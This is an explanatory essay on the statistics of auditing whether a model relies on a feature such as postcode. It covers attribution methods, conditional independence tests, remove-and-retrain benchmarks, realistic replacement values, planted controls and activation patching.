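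Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any two patterns of behaviour near an input, there are models that show those patterns and have the same attribution, so a test based on the attribution can't tell the patterns apart better than guessing. The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously near the input, that part of the baseline lies outside the range in question, and that the possible models include ones that behave one way near the input and another way further off. Neural networks easily meet this last condition, but a model known to be linear does not, because its behaviour near the input determines its behaviour everywhere.

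Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that drew this kind of inference, treating Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on a measure of survival. The theorem shows that the values alone couldn't justify that conclusion, though it doesn't show that the conclusion was wrong.

A theorem about the worst case might matter little if the models it describes never arose in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering the feature would, and whether changing the feature would move the output unusually far. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, such as LIME, sometimes did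 much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

These experiments are good evidence against treating an attribution as proof, but some of the reference answers they used may contain artifacts. The researchers found those answers by moving one feature by up to a tenth of its range while holding the others fixed, which is itself a perturbation test. Keeping the changes small should limit the problem, but it wouldn't remove it where features are closely tied together.

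The solution is to query the model directly. If the auditor knows a limit on how steeply the output can change, he can try random inputs close to the original and check whether the output changes. For ten features that may each change by 5 per cent, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a 1 per cent change in the output more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. A handful of queries would be enough for one feature, but the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

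An auditor who can query the lender's model therefore doesn't need attributions. But his queries measure only D, the total movement in the score, and don't show whether an applicant with these other entries could really have had the new postcode. Reliance depends on the applicants as well as the model, so even an auditor who knew the model's output for every possible input would still need to know which inputs are ordinary.

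### Using only real applicants

The auditor could avoid artifacts by leaving the applications unchanged. He would collect the records of real applicants and check whether those who differed only in postcode got different scores. If the model doesn't rely on postcode at all, score and postcode are conditionally independent given the other nineteen entries, meaning that once you know those entries, the postcode gives no further information about the score.

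*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2019) proves that no test can check this without further assumptions. Suppose the other entries vary continuously, and a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5 per cent of the time for every distribution in which score and postcode are conditionally independent. Then the test will also detect real dependence at most 5 per cent of the time, however large the sample or strong the dependence.

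The proof encodes one variable in the last decimal digits of another. For example, the lender might record incomes to many decimal places, and the last few digits might happen to encode the applicant's postcode. A model that read those digits instead of the postcode entry would give the same scores as a model that used the entry. The auditor could not use the records to tell the two models apart unless he knew which digits to examine.

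The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives a shorter proof that fits an audit well. Suppose a model that uses postcode has scored a million applications, no two of which match on the other nineteen entries. A lookup table listing each score beside those nineteen entries would reproduce all million scores without using postcode.

Suppose the auditor receives 400 records drawn at random from the million, with repeats allowed. They differ from the records of 400 new applicants only if the same application is drawn twice, and the probability of that is at most 400 × 399 / 2,000,000, or about 8 per cent. The total variation distance (TV) is therefore at most 0.08. A test that wrongly flags the lookup table no more than 5 per cent of the time can correctly flag the real model no more than 13 per cent of the time. With a billion applications,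 the 13 per cent limit falls to barely above 5 per cent, and the argument places no limit on the size of the table.

Testing whether scores differ between postcodes overall is much easier. The auditor can shuffle the postcodes among the applicants many times and compare the difference in the real data with the differences in the shuffled data. But people in different postcodes have different incomes, so he would probably find a difference even if the model ignored postcode. If the other entries took only a few values, he could shuffle postcodes only among applicants who matched on all of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this test stays within its stated error rate.

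With nineteen other entries, though, hardly any two applicants will match, even if the lender rounds every figure. An exercise in the same textbook is to prove that the power can exceed 5 per cent by at most the probability that two or more applicants in the sample match. If that probability is 2 per cent, the power is at most 7 per cent.

The auditor might group applicants who are merely similar. For this he has to assume that the mix of postcodes changes only gradually as the other entries change. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if he sorts n applicants into groups of width h, the false-alarm rate is at most:

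α + Lh√(2n)

Here α is the intended rate, such as 5 per cent, and L measures how fast the mix can change. Suppose L is 1, the auditor has 400 applicants, and there is only one other entry, spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. To keep the extra error below one percentage point, he needs groups about 0.00035 wide. That makes about 2,800 groups, and only about 28 pairs of applicants would share a group. With nineteen entries, almost no pairs would. Wider groups might work, but this formula wouldn't guarantee it.

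Shah and Peters point out that the impossibility also disappears if the auditor knows how postcodes are distributed among applicants with any given set of other entries. He rarely knows this exactly, so it matters how well he estimates it.

### Failures without hidden digits

A sensible lender wouldn't encode postcodes in the last digits of incomes, so an auditor may doubt that these results matter in practice. In *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025), He, Pogodin and colleagues share some of this doubt. They illustrate the theorem with two variables that seem related only because both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third variable, but they don't think such cases explain why popular tests fail so often on ordinary data.

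The tests that He et al. study predict two variables from a third and then check whether the prediction errors are related. The auditor would predict both the score and a measure of the postcode, such as its average house price, from the other nineteen entries. If applicants whose postcodes were cheaper than predicted also tended to score higher than predicted, this would suggest that the model used postcode. He et al. prove that if the predictions were perfect, a test of this kind could keep its error rate at the chosen level and, with enough data, detect any given dependence. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from errors in the predictions.

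Suppose scores and house prices both rise steeply at high rents, but the auditor predicts both with straight lines. Both predictions will be too low at high rents, so their errors will be related even if the model ignores postcode, and the auditor will wrongly reject the lender's claim.

More data can make this worse. Shah and Peters propose a test that multiplies the two prediction errors for each applicant and averages the products. If each variable is measured in units of its natural variation around a perfect prediction, and both predictions for each applicant are off by 0.1 of a unit in the same direction, the average product will be 0.01 too high. With 400 applicants, this is a fifth of the standard error and has little effect. With 40,000, it is twice the standard error, so the auditor will wrongly find reliance about half the time.

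His predictions should also improve with more data, and Shah and Peters show that their test remains valid if the predictions improve fast enough. Roughly, the product of the two predictions' average squared errors must shrink faster than 1/n. This condition is fairly mild, and an auditor can judge it more easily than the whole distribution of applicants. But the test measures only an average, so if a cheap postcode raised some applicants' scores and lowered others', the effects could cancel out and the test could miss them.

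Other tests give different weights to different kinds of applicant and can find such patterns. He and colleagues show that the choice of weights greatly affects power, but the weights they chose to make the test more sensitive also tended to produce more false alarms.

### Guarantees that hold only eventually

Shah and Peters require the 5 per cent limit to hold for every conditionally independent distribution at the same sample size, a standard many everyday tests don't meet. In 1956, Bahadur and Savage proved a similar impossibility result about testing whether an average is zero. Statisticians still use the t-test for this because, for each distribution with finite variance, its false-alarm rate approaches the intended level and its power approaches 100 per cent as the sample grows. They call this a pointwise guarantee.

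It was an open question whether conditional independence had a test as good as the t-test in this sense. Two earlier papers had claimed results that implied it did, but their proofs were faulty. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proved that no such test exists. For any test whose false-alarm rate eventually falls to 5 per cent or less under each conditionally independent distribution, there are cases of real dependence in which its power stays barely above 5 per cent however much data the auditor collects. This is true even if the auditor considers only dependent distributions with smooth densities.

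Sutherland also constructed a test that, given enough data, has more than 5 per cent power against every kind of dependence, and close to 100 per cent against any dependence stronger than a threshold chosen in advance. The test estimates the strength of the dependence on a scale from 0 to 1, and the chance that it rejects independence rises with the estimate until the estimate reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.10 and enough data, it would detect a dependence of 0.02 about 24 per cent of the time. If the auditor tried to detect every dependence reliably by lowering the threshold towards zero as he collected more data, the false-alarm rate would repeatedly come close to 100 per cent for some distribution without any dependence.

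A pointwise guarantee is of limited use to auditors, because it doesn't specify how much data is enough. With 400 records, a test with a nominal error rate of 5 per cent could have a true rate of 55 per cent for some lenders. To quantify the error rate, auditors have to assume something about the applicants, such as how sharply the mix of postcodes changes with rent. They should state this assumption and look for evidence for it, since their verdict may depend on it.

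### Writing down two models

The auditor can check his own plan with the method these proofs use. Before he runs the test, he writes down one model that relies on the feature and one that doesn't, both consistent with everything he already knows about the lender's system. He then works out what results the test would give for each. If the results would be the same, the test can't settle the question, and he should change it before spending money on a larger sample.

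Suppose most complaints about the lender come from one district, so the auditor plans to blank the postcodes of applicants who live there. He writes down two possible models. The first adds 0.10 to the refusal score of anyone from the district and treats a blank postcode like one from elsewhere. The second treats all real postcodes alike but subtracts 0.10 from the score if the postcode is blank.

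| Planned test | Model that penalises the district | Model that ignores real postcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Blank the postcodes of applicants from the district | Score falls by 0.10 | Score falls by 0.10 |
| Blank the postcodes of applicants from elsewhere | No change | Score falls by 0.10 |
| Give applicants from the district a postcode from elsewhere | Score falls by 0.10 | No change |

The first row shows the auditor's original plan, which can't tell the models apart even if he tests every applicant in the district. Adding some applicants from elsewhere would tell them apart with almost no extra work.

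He should then look for another pair that the improved plan can't tell apart. For example, a model might ignore real postcodes but take 0.10 off the score only when the postcode is blank and the property is cheap. If nearly all the cheap properties are in the district, the first two tests would give almost the same results for this model as for the one that penalises the district. The third test would still distinguish them, provided that similar applicants also live outside the district. Otherwise the new postcodes would create applications unlike any in the training data, and the change in score might again be an artifact.

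The results for the two models will often overlap without being identical, and the auditor can then calculate TV. Suppose the scores would fall by 0.06 on average if the model relied on postcode and by 0.05 if it didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in both cases. With 400 applicants, TV is 0.38, so a test at the 5 per cent level has at most 43 per cent power. With 10,000 applicants, TV is 0.99. But the larger sample helps only if the auditor has good reason to believe that the artifact is 0.05. If it could also be 0.06, a model that ignores postcode could give the same results as the one that relies on it, and TV would again be 0.

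Someone can explain the results of any test that uses only existing records by proposing a lookup table that ignores postcode, so the auditor needs grounds for ruling some models out. He could see from the weights that the lender's model isn't a lookup table. Queries could help too, because a lookup table has no score for an application that isn't on its list. Without access to either, he would have to argue that nobody would build such a model. That argument is reasonable for a lookup table but much weaker for a model that reacts oddly to blanks.

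If the auditor finds a plausible pair with the same results, he knows that the test can't decide between them. If he doesn't find one, he may not have thought of it. The lender knows its own system better, so the auditor could ask the lender to propose a pair before the test. If the lender later blames an artifact, he could also require it to write down a model that ignores postcode and would have produced the results. If that model depends on some odd reaction to blank postcodes, he can query the lender's system to see whether it reacts that way.

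## Making the perturbed inputs more realistic

If the auditor can't tell whether a result reflects the model's reliance on a feature or an artifact of the perturbation, he can try to reduce the artifact. He could have someone retrain the model on applications that contain blanks, or he could choose replacement values that keep every altered application realistic. Both approaches help, but they can change what the test measures.

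### Removing features and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It compares methods that rank the pixels of an image by importance:

1. Use the method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels, say 90 per cent of them, with the average colour.
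3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If the method found the pixels that matter, the new network should do badly. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and averaged the results.

On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the original network was right 76.68 per cent of the time. Removing a random 90 per cent of the pixels cut its accuracy to 0.5 per cent, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. Missing information therefore doesn't explain most of the original network's drop in accuracy. But the 63-point gap between the two networks doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar images, because the new network also learned to make better use of the remaining pixels.

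| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after removing the top 90% and retraining (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| By an edge detector that ignores the network | 65.94% |
| Plain gradients | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% |

Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients seemed to work without retraining, but did worse than chance with it. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of a gradient map, did far better.

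Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data with sixteen features, only four of which carried information. They ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed useless features, which made the bad ranking look good. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy held until they had removed all twelve useless features.

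The main problem for an audit is that the retrained network isn't the one being audited, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the lender blanks the postcode in every record and retrains. If rent and property value together carry nearly the same information as postcode, the new model will predict default almost as well as the old one. This shows that the lender could do without postcode, but the model that refused the applicant may still have used it.

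Hooker and colleagues argue that a fall in accuracy is better evidence, because it means the removed features were very likely informative to the original model. That is reasonable for a network that can use all its inputs. If the original model ignores some inputs, they advise masking them before retraining so the new model can't start using them. An auditor can't follow this advice for postcode, because he is trying to find out whether the model ignores it.

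### Better scores for less informative explanations

ROAR can also score a wrong explanation above a correct one. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) proves this with images of two pixels, each black or white at random, where the correct label is the colour of the first pixel. Suppose a badly trained model uses the second pixel, and an explanation correctly identifies it. ROAR deletes that pixel, but the retrained model can still predict every label from the first. ROAR therefore gives the correct explanation the worst possible score, and gives the best score to an explanation that always names the first pixel, whatever the model does.

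They then blurred real attribution maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another smoothing filter did so in 74.

The shape of the removed area seems to be the cause. A network can often infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a solid block may cover a bird's whole head. On a set of bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71 per cent accuracy, while removing a random rectangle of the same area left it with 28 per cent. No model was used to choose the pixels in either case. This casts some doubt on the two winners in the table above, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

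A variant called ROAD is meant to fix a different fault, in which the outline of the deleted region can reveal the label. Song and colleagues found that blurring also improved ROAD scores, in 78 of 81 comparisons.

The bias towards blurry maps may not matter to the lender, because an application form has no neighbouring pixels, but the leak could. If debt ratio appears in the explanations mainly for applicants who later default, the retrained model can use a blank debt ratio to predict default.

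### Keeping the important features

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, blame negative attributions for much of explanations' poor performance on ROAR. Suppose wings are strong evidence for "bird" and weaker evidence for "aeroplane". In a photograph of an aeroplane, wings get a negative score because they favour the wrong answer. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so it deletes wings from the birds and leaves them on the aeroplanes. The retrained network learns that wings now appear only on aeroplanes, and its high accuracy makes the explanation look bad.

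One proposal is to rank features by the size of the attribution, ignoring its sign, or to keep the top features and remove the rest. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a retrained network still classified 97.0 per cent of the digits correctly using only the tenth of the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked lowest. It classified 99.0 per cent correctly with the top tenth and 78.6 per cent with a random tenth. Integrated Gradients would therefore score worse than a random ranking under ROAR, but much better than a random ranking under the new test.

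To save time and stay closer to the original model, Cai and colleagues also suggest retraining only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into a decision. Using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes makes this 100 times faster than full retraining. Integrated Gradients again beat the random ranking on all three small datasets they tried, for example by 36.3 to 15.3 per cent on STL-10, a set of photographs.

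Cai and colleagues' main evidence is that the new tests rank Integrated Gradients above SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad above plain gradients, as they expected from theory, but nobody knew the true order. When Integrated Gradients did no better than chance on a newer type of network, they concluded that the method had failed there. They give plausible reasons, but a faulty test would have produced the same result. If the lender's model adds its penalty for postcode in the final layer, retraining that layer could also remove the penalty the auditor is looking for.

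### Training the model to expect gaps

A developer can deal with blanks before anyone uses the model. This would help with the problem Hase and colleagues raised, that a model's response to an unfamiliar placeholder depends partly on its random starting weights. Suppose the lender trains its model twice from different starting weights. Both versions give every real applicant the same score, and both add 0.10 for this applicant's postcode. The first adds 0.05 for a blank, while the second subtracts 0.05. Blanking her postcode therefore lowers her score by 0.05 in the first version and 0.15 in the second, although both rely on the postcode equally.

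One remedy is to add a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its words. This improved accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

It also made high test scores harder to find, as the BoolQ results showed. Hase and colleagues think that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a set of words that pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. A developer who searches for the explanation with the best score may therefore be selecting for artifacts.

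The great advantage over ROAR is that the auditor can test the model in use, one decision at a time. This works only if the developer trained the model that way from the start. If the lender retrains it after a complaint, the auditor will be testing a different model from the one that refused the applicant. Hase and colleagues also say they can't guarantee that the training removes all influence of the starting weights.

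An auditor who can't change the model could train a copy of it. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, continue training a copy on inputs with up to 10 per cent of their elements removed at random. Because the removals don't depend on any explanation, they can't reveal which elements an explanation selected, and the auditor can test every explanation on the same copy.

The test then removes no more than the copy has learned to handle. It removes a random half of the features the explanation names, up to a tenth of the whole input, and averages the results over 50 random choices. If an explanation names six of the twenty entries on the lender's form, half would be three, but a tenth of the form is two, so the test would blank two of the six at a time.

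Zheng and colleagues checked the method against a known answer by replacing more and more of an explanation method's output with noise. A good test should rank the noisier versions lower. The table gives the correlation between each test's ranking and the true ranking on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation, and −1 means a completely reversed order.

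| Explanation method | Plain removal | ROAR | Partial random removal, original model | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |

For Grad-CAM, plain removal and ROAR ranked the versions in nearly the reverse of the correct order. F-Fidelity's ranking was much better, though not perfect. Removing fewer features was enough for SmoothGrad-Squared, while Grad-CAM also needed the extra training.

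The benefit of retraining depends on how much missing inputs disturb the original model. Blanking a random 10 per cent of the pixels cut the CIFAR-100 network's accuracy from 73.2 to 41.8 per cent, whereas the retrained copy stayed at 73.0. For a classifier of film reviews, removing the same share of words lowered the original model's accuracy by less than three points, and Zheng and colleagues recommend simpler tests in such cases. An auditor can easily measure this drop in accuracy. But steady overall accuracy doesn't prove that individual scores are steady, and a refused applicant is concerned with her own score.

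F-Fidelity's results describe the copy that was given extra training, rather than the original model. In one experiment on detecting faults in boilers, the extra training raised accuracy on intact inputs from 82.2 to 86.4 per cent, so the copy must have decided some ordinary cases differently. If a copy gave the same score as the lender's model for every ordinary application, it would also rely on postcode to the same extent. But to confirm that, the auditor would have to compare the two models on applications with realistic changes of postcode, and if he could make those changes, he wouldn't need the copy.

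### Drawing realistic replacements

He might make such changes by drawing a new postcode from those that applicants with the same other entries tend to have. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, built a test on this idea. The auditor draws K replacement postcodes, scores the application with each, and calculates:

p = (1 + number of replacement scores at least as high as the original) / (K + 1)

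If he draws 99 postcodes and three of them give the applicant a score of 0.80 or more, p is 0.04. The null hypothesis is that her actual score tends to be no higher than the scores with replacement postcodes. He would reject this hypothesis at the 5 per cent level and call her postcode important.

Burns and colleagues chose this null hypothesis because conditional independence is too strict for a neural network, where changing any input usually changes the output at least slightly. But their test doesn't measure reliance either. Suppose the model adds 0.10 to an applicant's score because she lives in one of certain districts, and 60 per cent of similar applicants live in them too. About 60 of the 99 replacements will match her score, so p will be about 0.6, even though the model penalised her. Conversely, p would be 0.01 if her postcode raised her score by only 0.0001 more than any replacement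 did.

With perfect replacements, the test would flag at most about 5 per cent of all applicants even if the model used nothing but postcode. Each applicant's real postcode would come from the same distribution as its replacements, so it would rarely be among the most extreme. Burns and colleagues' simulations avoid this problem because the important values came from a different distribution, centred on 4, while the replacements were centred on 0. An auditor who wants to know how much the model relies on postcode should use the same draws to measure how far the score moves when the postcode is replaced.

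When an average of 20 per cent of the reported features were allowed to be false, the test found 98 per cent of the important features in a neural network with independent inputs and 72 per cent with correlated inputs. It found none in a model with sharp thresholds and correlated inputs, possibly in part because there were too few draws. With 100 draws, the p-value can't be below 1/101, so the correction for testing 100 features at once reports nothing unless at least five features reach that minimum.

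Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022) generalise the test in *SHAP-XRT*. The auditor chooses which entries to hold at the applicant's values and draws all the others from their distribution given those values. The null hypothesis is that also fixing her postcode does not change the distribution of the scores. If he fixes all nineteen entries other than the postcode, this becomes Burns and colleagues' test.

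If the auditor holds fewer features fixed, a model that ignores postcode can fail the test. Suppose the model uses only rent, and the auditor compares draws where only the postcode is fixed with draws where nothing is. Fixing an expensive postcode makes high rents more common, which changes the scores. The change correctly shows that postcode carries information about the score, but it doesn't contradict the lender's claim that the model doesn't rely on postcode.

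Teneggi and colleagues also show that a modest Shapley value proves little. For a model that scores from 0 to 1, their bound guarantees an average p-value below 0.05 only if the feature's average contribution, given the entries held fixed, is above 0.95. They call contributions between about −0.22 and 0.95 uninformative, so a lender can't cite a small contribution as proof that postcode had no effect.

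### When the replacements are wrong

The guarantees in both papers depend on the distribution the auditor samples from. The auditor has to estimate this distribution, and any test must make some assumption about how postcodes vary with the other entries.

If the total variation distance between the real postcodes and the replacements is 0.10, the test's error rate can rise from 5 to as much as 15 per cent.

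Pooling applicants makes a small error much more serious. If scores follow a bell curve and the replacements make them too low by a tenth of a standard deviation on average, the chance of wrongly flagging a single applicant rises only from 5 to 6 per cent. But a test comparing the average score of 400 applicants with their average after replacement would wrongly show a difference 64 per cent of the time.

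Burns and colleagues ran into this problem when they used an image generator to fill in a patch of empty sky in a photograph of an airship. The result looked unnatural. The classifier's probability for "airship" fell from 0.970 to 0.811, and the test counted the sky as important. They found that poor replacements explained many of their other strange results. The fault was visible in the picture, but an auditor might not notice that a postcode doesn't fit a rent.

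Bad replacements can also lead an auditor to wrongly clear a model. If the auditor's procedure nearly always replaces the applicant's postcode with another from the same district, the score will hardly change, even if the model penalises the whole district.

Plausible replacements pose another problem in text. Hase and colleagues tried filling gaps with words proposed by a language model and averaging the predictions. Accuracy was regularly more than ten points lower than with the best simple placeholder. They took this as a sign that the inputs were less familiar to the classifier, but the replacements may have changed the meaning of the text. In a review that mentions "a ___ film", both "dull" and "brilliant" are plausible, so a natural sentence can mean the opposite of the original.

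### Features with near-duplicates

Even perfectly realistic replacement values can hide a model's reliance on an input. Suppose a model outputs its first input, f = x1, and ignores a second input, x2. The two inputs have a correlation of 0.95, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

If the auditor replaces x1 with a value from a random applicant, the old and new values are independent, and the mean squared change in the output is:

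1 + 1 = 2

If he draws the replacement only from applicants with the same x2, both values vary around the same average, 0.95 × x2, with a variance of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. The mean squared change is then:

2 × 0.0975 = 0.195

The model is the same and uses only x1, yet the realistic test measures less than a tenth of the effect. With a correlation of 0.99, it would measure only 0.04.

Training the model on inputs with missing values has a similar result. If the model is predicting x1 itself, its best prediction when x1 is blank is 0.95 × x2, and the mean squared change in output from blanking x1 is only 0.0975. A model retrained without x1 would make the same prediction and still explain 90 per cent of the variation in the outcome.

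The earlier definition of R allows only values that similar applicants really have, so it counts 0.195 as reliance and the other 1.805 as artifact. But this model does not behave erratically on unrealistic inputs. Its output changed more under the random replacement only because x1 changed more. A large gap between the two tests can therefore mean either that the model behaves erratically on unrealistic inputs or merely that the feature has a near-duplicate.

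This means a lender could easily pass by adding a district code to the form alongside the postcode. If the auditor holds the district fixed, he can hardly change the postcode, and he can't change the district at all without changing the postcode. Tested one at a time, neither would seem to matter, even if location alone decided the score.

The auditor can guard against this by replacing the two entries together with a pair of values from another applicant. In the example, the mean squared change is then 2 again, and every pair is realistic. But he can't tell from this which entry the model uses, since f = x2 would also give 2. He can find out by replacing x1 alone and comparing the change in the output with the change in x1. Under both replacements of x1 alone, the output changes by exactly as much as x1, so the ratio is 1, whereas for a model that used only x2 it would be 0. For postcodes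 he would need a measure of distance, such as the difference in average house prices. The method fails if one entry determines the other.

The lender's claim should specify how the auditor will choose the new postcode and which entries will change with it. A claim such as "Postcode changes the score by less than 0.03 among applicants whose other entries are the same" may be true even of a model that scores people almost entirely by where they live. An applicant told that her postcode did not matter would then be misled.

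## Measuring the test's own error rates with planted cases and controls

The auditor won't know how often his test is wrong until he tries it on models whose reliance on the tested feature he already knows, however realistic the replacement values are. If he builds a postcode penalty into a model and the test doesn't find it, the test has missed a real effect. He can also run the test on a model that he knows doesn't rely on postcode. Any change in that model's scores when postcode is replaced must be an artifact, and he can measure how large it is.

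### Planting reliance and counting detections

A positive control is a case in which the model is known to rely on a particular feature. Suppose the auditor builds 40 models like the lender's, each from a different sample of past applications, and makes each one add 0.05 to the refusal scores of applicants from a particular district. He mixes them with models that have no such penalty, so that whoever runs the test doesn't know which is which. The test finds the penalty in 34 of the 40, so its estimated power is 85 per cent. With so few models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 71 to 93 per cent. If the test had found the penalty in 340 of 400 models, the interval would be 81 to 88 per cent. For similar reasons, drug regulators want evidence that a trial can detect a real effect, which they call assay sensitivity.

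The interval assumes that the 40 results are independent. If the auditor had planted all 40 penalties in copies of a single model, one quirk of that model could determine many of the results, and the interval would be too narrow.

The estimate also applies only to reliance similar to what he planted. A test that usually finds a penalty of 0.05 may rarely find one of 0.03. Its power can also depend on the form of the penalty. Suppose 20 of the models penalise everyone from the district, while the other 20 penalise only applicants with low debt ratios, because a high debt ratio already leads to a refusal. If the test catches all 20 of the simple penalties and 14 of the conditional ones, its power against conditional penalties is 70 per cent, with an interval from 48 to 85 per cent. Using the overall figure would understate the chance of a false clearance for a lender whose model has a conditional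 penalty.

The auditor can plant a penalty by adding it to the output of a finished model, which fixes its size exactly but may make it easier to find than one a model would learn. Or he can raise the default rate for one district in the training records and let the model learn the penalty. This is more realistic, but he then has to work out how large the learned penalty is.

The auditor can estimate how often the test raises a false alarm by running it on models without a penalty. If it flags none of 40, the true rate could still be as high as 7 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 5 per cent, the auditor would need 59 such models with no false alarms.

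### Measuring the artifact where there is no reliance

For a negative control, the auditor perturbs an input that he knows the model doesn't rely on. If that input is the postcode, he needs models that take the postcode as an input but have learned nothing from it. A model with no postcode input would be useless, because it can't react to a blank postcode at all.

He can get them by shuffling the postcode column before training. Each applicant then has a random postcode, which carries no information about default. A model trained on these records may still pick up a few accidental patterns, and he will count their effect as artifact, so his estimate will be slightly too high.

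Suppose he trains 20 of these reference models and blanks the postcodes in each. The refusal score falls by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.015 between models. If the artifacts follow a bell curve, he can be 95 per cent confident that the average artifact for models of this kind is below 0.026. But the lender's one model could have an artifact well above the average. The 95 per cent upper limit for a single further model is 0.047, so he should use this as his artifact bound, the largest artifact he believes the perturbation could have produced. He also needs a lower limit, here −0.007, because a negative artifact can hide reliance.

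Training reference models on shuffled postcodes works better for testing blanks than for testing swaps. In Hooker and Mentch's example, random swaps made an irrelevant feature look important because they created combinations that were absent from the forest's training data. If they had shuffled that feature before training, the training data would have included those combinations and most of the artifact would have disappeared. Shuffling postcodes also puts farming postcodes with city-centre rents in the reference models' training data, so the auditor would underestimate how much a random swap disturbs the lender's model. The auditor could instead leave the postcodes in place and replace the real outcomes with simulated ones that depend only on the other nineteen entries. Odd combinations would then be as rare in the reference models' training data as in the lender's.

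Whichever method he uses, he has to assume that the artifact in the lender's model is no larger than his bound. He can't test this assumption without already knowing how much that model relies on postcode. It may also be wrong, because the reference models have learned to ignore postcodes and may barely react to a blank, whereas a model that gives postcodes a lot of weight may react strongly. The bound could therefore be least reliable for the models he most wants to catch.

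### Allowing for a difference between the controls and the audited model

The same problem arises in audits of language models' exam scores. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) ask whether a model does better on public test questions because it saw them in training. They compare its accuracy on the published wording with its accuracy on new wordings of the same questions. A new wording may be harder or easier, so the gap reflects both earlier exposure and the rewording, much as D combines reliance and artifact. To estimate the effect of rewording alone, they wrote questions that had never been public and reworded those too.

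The effect of rewriting might differ between the private and public questions, so they add an explicit allowance for this, which they call the transport radius. They simulated audits with 800 questions in each set and a true difference of 0.05:

| Allowance for a difference | How often the interval contained the true value | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.5% | 0.095 |
| 0.025 | 93.1% | 0.145 |
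| 0.05 | Over 99.9% | 0.195 |

An auditor who treated the private questions as a perfect guide would have been wrong more than half the time, despite an impressively narrow interval. The lender's auditor can make a similar allowance. If he thinks the artifact in the lender's model could exceed that of the reference models by 0.02, he should raise his bound from 0.047 to 0.067. He can't determine the size of the allowance from the controls, so it is sensible to fix several values in advance and report the result for each, as Opoku and Banahene did.

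An audit also needs enough controls. Opoku and Banahene had 200 public questions from each of two tests, but only 60 private control questions for the first and 40 for the second. Uncertainty about the private questions made their final intervals very wide, and they recommend having at least as many controls as audited items. For one model, accuracy on the private questions was 8.8 points lower with the original wording than with the rewritten wording. Once they allowed for the fact that this figure came from only 40 questions, the result was inconclusive. If they had treated the figure as exact, they would have concluded that the model had benefited from seeing the public questions.

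Positive controls showed how much their method could miss. They deliberately trained four models on some of the public questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on those questions and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen, so comparing the two wordings would reveal only about 6 points of the gain. Their rule for declaring that a model had benefited from exposure would also detect a planted ten-point advantage in only 5 to 11 per cent of audits. The rule flagged nothing when they applied it to five open models on two tests. If the ten comparisons were independent, that would happen roughly 30 to 60 per cent of the time even if every model had such an advantage on both tests. Their intervals are more informative, and in four of the ten comparisons they rule out an advantage much above five points from the exact wording.

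### Copying internal states between runs

Researchers often use activation patching to test explanations in which a model relies on an internal component. They save part of the model's internal state while it processes one input, copy it into a run on another input, and see whether the output changes. For example, a language model might continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he". If researchers copy in part of the state from the same sentence about a queen and the model continues with "she", they may conclude that this part carries the subject's gender.

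A part copied from one state may not fit with the rest of another. Suppose each state is a pair of numbers, and natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle even though both original states were natural. Grant and colleagues prove that for almost any shape of natural region, some such copies land outside it.

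This is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but Grant and colleagues built a tiny network in which it isn't. The network gives class A inputs a positive score and class B inputs a score of zero. They added the average difference between the two classes' internal states to each of two class B states. The scores rose to 0.5 and 0.25, which seems to confirm that the difference encodes the class. But all of the 0.5 came from a unit that is inactive for every natural input of either class. When they moved the altered state that scored 0.5 to the nearest point among the class A states, the unit became inactive and the score returned to zero.

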